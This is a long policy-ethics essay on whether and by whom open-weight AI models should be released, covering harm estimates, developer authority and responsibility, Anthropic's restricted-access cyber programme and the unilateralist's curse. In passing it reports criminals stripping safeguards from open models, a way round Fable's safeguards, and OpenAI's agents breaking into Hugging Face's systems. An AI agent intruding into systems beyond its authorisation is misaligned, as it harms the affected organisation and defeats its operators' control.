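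Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack by post that would have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would panic and act. In the terms of the example above, he expects a harm of 20 or 50 before one of 2,000.

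Alexander concedes that biological terrorism is a strong counterexample. It is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, in which case the first incident would be the catastrophe. How likely this is depends on how often people try. If AI takes a year to get from one level to the other and attempts occur at random about once every five years, the chance of a warning during that year is 18%. If they occur about twice a year, it is 86%. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should alarm governments in time. Both are plausible, but governments might just as easily respond to a wave of hacking with laws that address only hacking.

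A further difficulty for his plan is that a ban would stop new open-weight releases, but the model behind the incident and every other model published before the ban would stay in circulation. Acting late therefore works best where defences can catch up with those models, as they probably can for most hacking, and works badly where one model is enough for repeated attacks and there is no good defence. Governments also need to notice the warning, and an attacker who runs a model privately may leave no sign that AI was involved.

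### Present and future people

So far the example has treated the harm as fixed at 2,000, but its size depends on which people we count. Bostrom pointed out in his 2017 paper on openness that the answer may depend on whether we give priority to people alive now or count everyone who might ever live.

Openness probably speeds up the development and spread of AI. That speed can matter a great deal to people alive today. For example, a patient with an incurable disease benefits from a new treatment only if it arrives in her lifetime, so she might reasonably accept some extra risk to get it sooner. To someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, a delay of a few years matters little, because later generations would still get the treatment. Human extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing, so even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long wait.

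Suppose the harm is 2,000 if only living people count, and 20,000 if future people count as well. With the larger figure, publishing now is worth 120 − 1,000 = −880. Waiting for the test that catches half of the dangerous cases is worth 58.5 − 500 = −441.5, so keeping the model closed for good is better than either. Waiting and then publishing would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than about 94% of the dangerous cases.

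This assumes that the harm reaches future people and the benefit does not. If the model also speeds up discoveries that every later generation uses, the benefit should grow too, and if both grow tenfold, the choice stays the same. Counting future people therefore favours restriction only when the possible harm would last much longer than the benefits, as extinction would. A criminal who shuts down a hospital for a week causes terrible harm, but almost all of it falls on people alive now. The patient and the person who cares about the distant future therefore have little to disagree about when a model's main danger is hacking of that kind, but they would disagree about a model that might help someone start a pandemic from which humanity never recovered.

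## Developers as decision-makers: ownership, knowledge and responsibility

Even if people never agree on how to weigh such harms, somebody has to decide whether to publish a model, usually the developer. Moonshot could publish Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic could hold back Claude Mythos because each had its model's weights, though having the weights doesn't necessarily give a developer the right to decide.

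Three arguments try to supply the right. Each combines a fact about the developer with a principle about who should decide.

| Ground | Fact | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer made the model and owns it | Owners may do as they like with their property |
| Knowledge | The developer knows the model best | Whoever knows most should decide |
| Responsibility | The developer will bear the blame if the release goes badly | Whoever will bear the blame should decide |

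Anyone who accepts both the fact and the principle in one row should conclude that the release decision belongs to the developer.

### Ownership

Moonshot paid for the staff and computing power that produced K3.1 Pro, although the model also learned from text that other people wrote. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that if Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, they relied on work that other companies had paid for. Some people dispute the accusations of distillation. Even if Moonshot owns its model outright, that does not entitle it to do whatever it likes with it.

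A farmer who owns a heap of straw may keep it, sell it or let it rot, but he may not burn it on a windy day beside his neighbour's barn. The neighbour objects to the risk to his barn and claims none of the straw, and his objection would be just as good if the farmer had grown it all himself.

Owners impose some risks on strangers without asking. Someone who drives her own car endangers pedestrians and could never get permission from all of them, but she doesn't set the speed limit or mark her own driving test. A developer may likewise publish a small translation model without consulting anybody, because it adds hardly any danger to what people already live with. If a model could seriously harm strangers, somebody other than its owner should set the limits.

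Ownership is a better reason for keeping a model closed than for releasing it. Publishing the weights gives strangers copies that the company can never take back, while withholding them leaves people without something they might want. Rules that protect customers who depend on the company's service limit how it runs that service, but they don't require it to give the model away.

### Knowledge

A developer knows what went into its model and has usually tested it for longer than anyone else. The developer knows much less about how quickly clinics install updates or what criminals are planning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that after an open release, the developer can also no longer see how people use the model.

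Even complete knowledge would not by itself give a developer the authority to decide whether to release a model. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command. A doctor knows more about surgery than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The hospitals that criminals might attack with GLM-5.3 did not consent to its release.

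Estlund requires a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and he excludes some views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others. He does not demand everyone's consent, because most people have never consented to their own government. Even if the pope knows God's will, an atheist can reasonably doubt it, so the state may not coerce the atheist on the pope's word. Z.ai's safety team might likewise be the best judges in the world of GLM-5.3's dangers, but a hospital manager who cannot check their work, and who reads that Anthropic's experts were alarmed, can reasonably doubt that they are.

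Z.ai exposed the hospital to a danger that the hospital could not refuse. Estlund writes about states, and Z.ai did not command the hospital to do anything, but imposing such a danger needs a justification for much the same reason as a command does. The comparison works only where the danger is serious, since a new novel also affects people who never agreed to it, yet publishing one does not need this kind of justification.

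The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded by Estlund. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of their online debate at Cato Unbound, he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to circular. The test does leave open who decides which doubts are reasonable, so a developer could dismiss all its critics as unreasonable.

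Estlund agrees, though, that numbers and fairness are not enough, because otherwise a country could replace elections with a coin flip, which would cost less. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where people should respect even a wrong verdict, partly because the evidence, cross-examination and discussion make a right one more likely. Expert witnesses contribute important knowledge to a trial but don't deliver the verdict, and a developer's knowledge gives it a similar claim to be heard.

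Other philosophers doubt that the experts are good enough or easy enough to recognise. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that many political questions are too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise. *Authority and Expertise* adds that citizens in a diverse society often have no reason to follow experts, or have reason to follow different ones. Both points apply to open models, since careful specialists can reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

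### What the companies stand to gain

The people who know a model best usually also make money from it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, more than twice what most hosts charged for the open model Kimi K3. Anthropic loses revenue whenever a customer decides the open model is good enough. Artzi thinks open models threaten the very high valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

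Artzi finds as much self-interest among supporters of open models as among their opponents. Nvidia, the chip company, benefits when many firms run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Moonshot's open releases help its business. Hugging Face makes money from a site where people share models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face proposed a settlement that included $100 million for what looked to Artzi like a gift to its own platform. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind and has deliberately left Google out of his discussion.

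The companies' arguments may still be right. Artzi accepts that safety is a valid concern, since safeguards that sometimes fail are better than none, just as a pistol is safer in a locked cabinet than on a table. Other laboratories can also check Anthropic's results by repeating its tests of GLM-5.3.

Self-interest matters more when a company claims the right to decide. A judge who owns shares in a firm in her case has to step aside even if she would have ruled correctly, because nobody else can tell whether the shares influenced her, and she may not be able to tell either. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, it gave up sales, which suggests that it took the danger seriously. But it also gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

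The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that good intentions are not enough, because companies keep voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. Abiri's main subject is the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave. He praises its seriousness, but says that publishing its reasons does not make a company accountable to the people affected. He thinks Anthropic behaved well in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but he also thinks such questions should not depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive.

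### Whether the developer is to blame

A developer that claims the right to decide because it will bear the blame cannot also say that criminals alone are responsible for what they do with its model. Defenders of open release often make this second claim, reasoning that a person's free choice to do harm relieves those who acted earlier of responsibility. It does not always do so. A shop that sells a kitchen knife does nothing wrong if the buyer later chooses to stab someone. But if the buyer had been shouting that he was about to kill his brother, the shopkeeper would share the blame for selling him the knife, even though the buyer's choice was just as free.

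The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, deals with acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not wrong in itself.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke discusses the doctrine of double effect in Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). In her example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children, and hits a pedestrian. The swerve is permissible. The driver would still have achieved everything she wanted if the pedestrian had escaped, whereas someone who uses a bystander as a human shield needs the bystander to be in the way.

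A developer that publishes a model to help defenders would also be delighted if nobody misused it. But Uniacke does not think such cases fit the doctrine neatly, because the harm is less certain than in the driver's case and comes through another person. A closer match is a careful bartender who knows that one of her customers will eventually drive home drunk. Uniacke holds that people must answer for someone else's harmful act if they could reasonably foresee it and they provided the means or the opportunity. This means they must justify their own part in it, and they are to blame only if they have no justification or excuse. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

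This helps explain why publishing a model differs from withholding one. In another of her examples, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The person who refuses foresees the torture but has not given the torturers the means to do it. A developer that keeps its model closed is in a similar position if criminals attack a hospital with other tools.

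Seumas Miller, in the same collection, proposes a "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm. Miller limits the principle to cases where the others would do the harm if they got the chance, and he allows exceptions, such as giving guns to the police. He also reserves the term "dual use" for new ways of doing very great harm. A baseball bat doesn't qualify, even though it can break a skull, because people have always been able to hit one another with heavy objects. This standard covers a model that could help design a pathogen but not one that writes insulting emails.

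Miller's account of joint action is useful because hundreds of people may work on a single model. People act jointly when each does a part, relying on the others, to achieve a shared aim. An engineer who only cleaned the data therefore cannot say she had no part in the release. A criminal who later downloads the model does not share the team's aim, so his crime is not part of their joint action. The developers are indirectly responsible for it because they supplied the means. Miller holds scientists on weapons programmes directly responsible, as a group, for the weapons' existence. Most model developers deserve a milder judgment because, unlike those scientists, they did not set out to make weapons.

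### Three misuses

Suppose a developer publishes a model with strong hacking skills, hoping to help defenders. It knows that people have retrained many earlier open models to do harmful things, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes. A gang removes the safeguards and shuts down a hospital. On Uniacke's account, the developer must answer for the attack even though it did not know which gang would carry it out, just as the bartender doesn't know which customer will drive home drunk. Its best defence is that the benefits were large enough and that it could not have achieved them more safely. That defence is weak if it could have given the model to hospitals and software companies a few months before publishing it.

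A licence that forbids hacking would not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

Suppose a stalker uses a small model that identifies birds by their songs to work out where a woman filmed her videos, from the birds in the background. Nobody on the team that built the model had thought of this, and careful testing would probably not have revealed it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would by default assign full responsibility to everyone who helped cause the harm, whatever they intended. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses his view but focuses on whether the maker of a tool could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If not, there is less reason to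 blame the maker. The bird team therefore seems blameless, though a team that had done no testing could not use this excuse.

Once the team learns about the stalker, it can blur the locations that same afternoon if it runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can do little more than warn people. Every developer that publishes weights knows that somebody may find a misuse it never imagined. It is therefore responsible for giving up the power to respond, even when nobody could blame it for failing to foresee that particular misuse.

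In the third case, a researcher writes to a developer a week before release and shows that, with ten minutes of work, she can get its model to attack a common brand of hospital scanner. The developer publishes on schedule, and someone carries out the attack. The developer can no longer claim that it had no way of knowing. But a warning doesn't by itself make a release wrong. Developers receive many warnings, some mistaken and some from competitors, and if every warning required a delay, a rival could block a release by sending one each week. The developer has a duty to check warnings, and it must put more effort into checking those that are more specific and serious. If it checked honestly and found nothing, it deserves much less blame than if it never opened the message.

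If the developer confirms the problem and still believes the benefits justify release, it should at least tell the scanner's manufacturer first. Uniacke similarly says that the driver should sound her horn as she swerves.

Developers are to blame for some of what strangers do with their models, but it doesn't follow that they should decide whether to release them. A surgeon is to blame for a careless operation, but she still needs the patient's consent to operate. Bearing the blame is also different from bearing the loss. If an attack causes $5 billion of damage and a court takes everything from a developer worth $500 million, the victims still lose $4.5 billion, and no court can compensate someone who died. Responsibility gives developers a duty to test their models, to warn of dangers and sometimes to refuse to release a model. Nobody may order a developer's staff to publish a model they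 believe would help someone commit mass murder, but being to blame for the harm doesn't give them the right to publish a model over everyone else's objections.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic has tried to spread the benefits of one powerful model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says "allows us to make it available to all users". If a question triggers them, a less capable model often answers instead. Only approved applicants can use Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to their work.

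Anthropic's reasons are close to Miller's principle. It writes that "Making a model as capable as Fable 5.2 generally available comes with risks", and names large cyberattacks and biological weapons among them. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", but adds that "defenders also need access to the best tools".

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to roughly 50 organisations that looked after important software, and in June it added about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

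| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

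The clinic's director could apply for Defense Access. She would need her passport or another identity document, the clinic's registration details, a description of its security work, and multi-factor authentication to protect against stolen passwords. Anthropic would normally record what the clinic typed to check for misuse. Since she has no security staff, she would probably do better to hire a firm that uses Mythos for its clients, but the firm needs separate approval for that. The hospitals and clinics with the weakest defences are therefore among those least able to use the model directly.

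Anthropic sets the criteria and judges the applications, though the US government helps review those for Specialized Access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation, including doubts about its identity, a main business other than defending against attacks, and a legal environment in which a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but an honest hospital could be rejected because of its country's laws, which it cannot change.

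A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks the policies it wrote. OpenAI's equivalent may be stricter. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer posted a reply in which support said that verification could not be retried or appealed.

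*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American security think tank, argues that restrictions of this kind concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Its most telling example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. When a question triggered a safeguard, a weaker model answered it. Anthropic told users about the switch for most safeguards, but not for the one against distillation. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made that switch visible too. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as a form of interference, so for those two days the company was using the power that critics of closed models fear, even if it had a good reason to discourage copying.

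On 12 June Amazon told the White House about a way round Fable's safeguards. The government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the order was so hard to follow. The Stimson Center concludes that countries relying on American models could lose them overnight. The government lifted the ban some weeks later but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. A hospital outside the United States could therefore have lost access even though neither it nor Anthropic chose that.

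The think tank also argues that restricting access draws money and attention away from better defences. This part of its case is weaker, because the think tank mentions a proposed $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency but does not show that restrictions on Mythos had anything to do with the cut. A developer can also restrict access while supporting better defences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

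The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but says "it will not be an evergreen solution". In June it expected an open model with similar abilities within a year, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Restricting Mythos therefore gave defenders a few months. It also kept the decision reversible, which is an advantage over publishing the weights, but that doesn't show that Anthropic alone should decide who gets access.

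### What a developer can claim

A developer can claim the right to refuse to publish a model and to make most of the technical and commercial choices, including what to train, which data to remove, what safeguards to build and what to charge. It can decide alone to publish a model when the danger to the public stays within limits that someone else has set. If a model could do grave harm, the developer is entitled to present its evidence and have it taken seriously, but someone else must give the final permission to publish. The developer is also not entitled to the final say on who may use a closed model that hospitals need to protect themselves. It can run the checks, because it knows how people misuse the model, but someone independent should hear appeals.

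Where no such body exists yet, developers have to decide. The first person to reach a road accident may direct traffic, and should use what she knows about the road, but she has to hand over when the police arrive. Abiri similarly calls Anthropic's constitution a placeholder for public institutions that nobody has built. A developer in this position should prefer steps that others can later reverse, and should give them the information they need to do so. It should also remember that other developers are deciding too, because developers acting separately can cause harm even if each of them is careful.

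## Why separate decisions by many developers lead to too much release

Even a careful developer can misjudge a release. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with nearly the same abilities. If nine decide that release is too dangerous but the tenth disagrees and publishes, the public still gets those abilities.

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action alone, it happens too often. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, thinking they "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Their restraint made no difference once Austin acted, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

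### How the chance of a mistake grows

Suppose N agents are considering the same action. Its true value to everyone is V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each agent's estimate equals V plus an independent random error, and each agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

If V is −1, an agent wrongly acts when its error is greater than 1. More generally, the error has to be greater than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no greater than x. Then one agent holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

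P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Now let V be −1 and let the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |

The agents in the last row are as careful as the agent in the first, and none of them is biased towards action. If ten of them averaged their estimates, they would usually get close to the truth. But the group acts on its highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth the more agents there are. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value most.

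Each AI developer has its own models, so the action they share is making a certain level of ability public. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and Z.ai published a model with similar hacking skills a few months later. N is the number of developers that have reached that level, and it grows as others catch up. Developers also mostly rely on their own judgment. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

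### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation who want to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone, enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is collective deliberation. Before publishing weights, a developer would show its test results and reasoning to other developers able to publish a similar model, and ask why they had held back. Something like this happened in 2019, when the programmer Connor Leahy tried to copy the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, and planned to publish the result. In *Addendum* he asked readers for arguments that might change his mind, and he eventually decided not to release the weights. His copy had turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he gave up little. Deliberation is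 harder between competing companies, and the details they would need to share may be dangerous. People can also disagree even when they know the same facts.

A developer can also allow for the chance that it is wrong without consulting anyone. Its decision changes what the public gets only if every other developer able to publish has decided not to. So it should judge the release as if all of them had examined the question and decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction reason in a similar way when they offer less than they think an item is worth.

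Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case. They assume that everybody uses the same threshold, and that the values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Two agents should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1. If the threshold is 1 and the true value is −1, an agent acts wrongly only if its error is greater than 2. The chance that at least one of four agents does so is about 9%, compared with 49.9% when the threshold is 0.

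This caution prevents few clearly good releases. If V is 1, at least one of the four developers still publishes 94% of the time. If V is 0.5, the figure is 77%. But the method depends on everyone using it. If one developer adopts the threshold and the other three do not, the chance of a bad release falls only to 42%. No developer can measure a release in these units, so the practical advice is only that the case for publishing should be stronger when more developers could publish.

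The third approach is moral deference, in which a developer keeps its own opinion but lets a rule decide whether it acts. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lift the curse, because only one person's errors would then matter. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if a majority would probably have agreed. With five agents and a true value of −1 for acting, a majority wrongly votes to act 3.1% of the time, whereas at least one agent acts 57.8% of the time if each decides alone.

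Scientists have managed something like this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

A developer that took moral deference seriously would postpone its release and propose a vote, but it would then have to decide who votes. If only developers with a model of this kind take part, the vote excludes anyone who thought such models too dangerous to build, as well as the people a mistake would hurt. If developers follow national law instead and countries disagree, the most permissive country decides for all of them.

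### Money, shared mistakes and different values

The agents in the model care only about the common good. AI companies also want to make money, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that this can lead them to withhold too much or to publish too readily.

The two effects do not cancel out, because one company keeping its model closed for profit does not stop another from publishing for profit. If each of four developers adds 0.5 to its estimate because publishing would be good for business, the chance that at least one publishes a model with a value of −1 rises from 49.9% to 77%. Self-interest also makes a developer's restraint less informative to the others. If OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private mainly because it sells subscriptions, another developer learns little about how dangerous publication would be.

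A company's public position is not a reliable guide to its interests. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open models, had 235 signatories by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Among them was Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone who runs such models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that both still depend on selling closed models.

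AI developers' errors are probably not independent either, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made the same error, the chance of a bad release would stay at 15.9% however many developers there were. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, four developers produce a bad release about 37% of the time. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but also make the remedies less effective. When every developer relies on a test that misses a dangerous ability, neither a discussion nor a vote will reveal it.

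The hardest assumption to defend is that a release has the same true value for everyone. Microsoft's letter counts American leadership in AI as a benefit, but a hospital in Kenya may not. Two developers could agree on every forecast and still disagree about a release because one cares more about the privacy of dissidents and the other about the safety of hospitals. Neither would be mistaken, so it is unclear what "too much release" means. The developer whose values most favour release would still decide for everyone else, but better information would not solve the problem, and the objection would be that the developer lacked the legitimacy to make that decision.

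Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, and he wants mandatory tests before release to find out. Tests could show whether a model helps attackers, but not how much an American lead is worth.

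### In defence of acting alone

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. Suppose a researcher's computer search finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. She should probably pass it on even though she may be too optimistic, because the many later stages of drug testing are designed to catch such mistakes. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless, even if most of those ideas fail.

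Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three, but expressly excluded the AI of 2016. Open release today fits his description well. It has no equivalent of the later drug trials, because anyone can use a model as soon as the weights are out. He also thought small companies had less need to worry than giants like Google, because governments could more easily regulate a small company's products away afterwards. But with open weights, copies of a small company's model would survive the regulation.

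The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that another rule in favour of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done good on balance if everyone in history had followed it. The essay builds on this concession by pointing out that much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It adds that people who act alone already face plenty of obstacles, including loyalty to friends, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things.

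Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember. They also say the curse could have been useful in the past, when people were too deferential, because acting alone too often partly offset this. If so, its value now depends on how deferential people still are. AI developers don't seem very deferential about release. Publishing a model brings customers and admiration, and hundreds of companies have signed a letter supporting open release.

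Others could also have reversed a mistake in the essay's examples more easily than they could reverse a release. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and a hospital that saw no benefit from this could have stopped. According to the essay, some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, do call for special caution, but well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor there.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers to the press is a harder case for the principle. These secret documents revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak, but as a reader commented under the essay, many of them had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. A vote that included the public might have gone the other way, so the principle can lead to opposite decisions depending on who counts as part of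 the group.

Another reader suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is good advice for developers, because a vote is much more informative if the voters formed their opinions separately. A developer that thinks its rivals are too cautious should say so publicly, but can still wait for their agreement before releasing its model.

### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse, when one party can block something that all the others want. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. Similarly, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most of its resolutions.

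Suppose a model would do more good than harm, with a value of 1. A single body with a veto would wrongly refuse its release 15.9% of the time. If five bodies must all approve, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 57.8%, the same as the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly publishes a model with a value of −1. The principle of conformity therefore applies to vetoes too, and a body about to block a release alone should ask why all the others approved it.

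| Votes needed out of five | Harmful model approved (V = −1) | Beneficial model refused (V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57.8% | Almost never |
| Three | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five | Almost never | 57.8% |

A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken release, so it may be reasonable to require four of the five votes for a model that could do grave harm. Requiring all five adds very little safety and blocks most of the good releases.

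### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A few months after Leahy held back, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own copy of the full GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language models had built it with about $50,000 worth of computing. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. In its letter, Microsoft applies similar reasoning to countries, warning that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

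Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Its premise is that the release changes little, and its conclusion is that the developer does nothing wrong.

The reasoning about outcomes is sound in principle. The philosopher MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, someone else would have taken it and saved nine, so her taking it saves only one extra life a week. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the harm a developer adds by releasing its own may be just as small. But the rival's model would also provide most of the benefit, so the developer cannot dismiss the harm as inevitable and still take full credit for the good.

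A developer cannot easily show that its release makes no difference. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they could have bought it from the United States. The political theorist Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, replies that a willing competitor is not enough. The seller also has to know how much the competitor can supply, when, and at what price. Similarly, a developer would have to ask when the rival model will arrive, how capable it will be and who will be able to run it. A two-month delay can matter a great deal while software companies are still fixing flaws in their products.

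A model that is already public is much better evidence than a prediction. OpenAI had such evidence for gpt-oss, since open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already did about as well as it did in biology (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

The answer also depends on which users the developer considers. Commey's illustrative figures imply that, if one developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of getting a good substitute within a year, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing gives both groups the model, which raises the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. An amateur criminal who could not steal or build a substitute gains almost the full 100 points. A developer who argues that attackers would have got the model anyway may therefore be nearly right about a spy agency but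 wrong about the amateur.

The argument is also weaker for models than for jobs and most arms sales, because publishing a model does not stop a rival from publishing one too. The charity worker who takes the job keeps her replacement out of it, and a police force that buys British tear gas needs less American gas. MacAskill praises Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A developer might similarly hope to do less harm than its rival by publishing first, with better safeguards, but if the rival publishes too, criminals can use the less protected model.

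A rival beaten to a release may also hurry to publish a better model, in which case the first release has brought the whole series of releases forward. Todd (2012) makes a similar point about careers in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, which criticises simple replaceability arguments because one replacement sets off a chain of others. Someone who loses a charity job to another applicant takes a different job, and so displaces someone else.

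Even if a release makes no difference, the developer may still be to blame. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who finds a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier will spare nineteen if Jim shoots one. Many people think Jim may do it, partly because that villager will die whatever he does. Victor Tadros changed the story so that there is only one villager and Jim gets some jellybeans for shooting him. The villager would still die anyway, but it seems plainly wrong for Jim to shoot him. The comparison with a developer is not exact, because Jim intends a death and a developer only foresees misuse. But it shows that "he would have died anyway" is not a complete defence, and that it matters what Jim gains and for whom.

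Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would sell only if it made no difference from those who would sell regardless. A developer can tell which kind it is by asking whether it would cancel the release if it learned that nobody else was close to publishing. If it would release the model anyway, it is using the rival as an excuse. A developer that never checked whether a rival was ready cannot defend itself afterwards by pointing out that one happened to be.

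The argument fails most clearly when every developer uses it. Suppose two developers have similar models. If only one publishes, the release does 95 units more harm than good. If both publish, the second model adds no harm and brings 5 units of benefit through competition. A developer that wants to do good should therefore publish only if it is more than 95% sure that the other will. But if both are that sure, both publish, and each is right about the other. The world is then 90 units worse off than if both had waited, although each developer can truthfully say that its own release added no harm.

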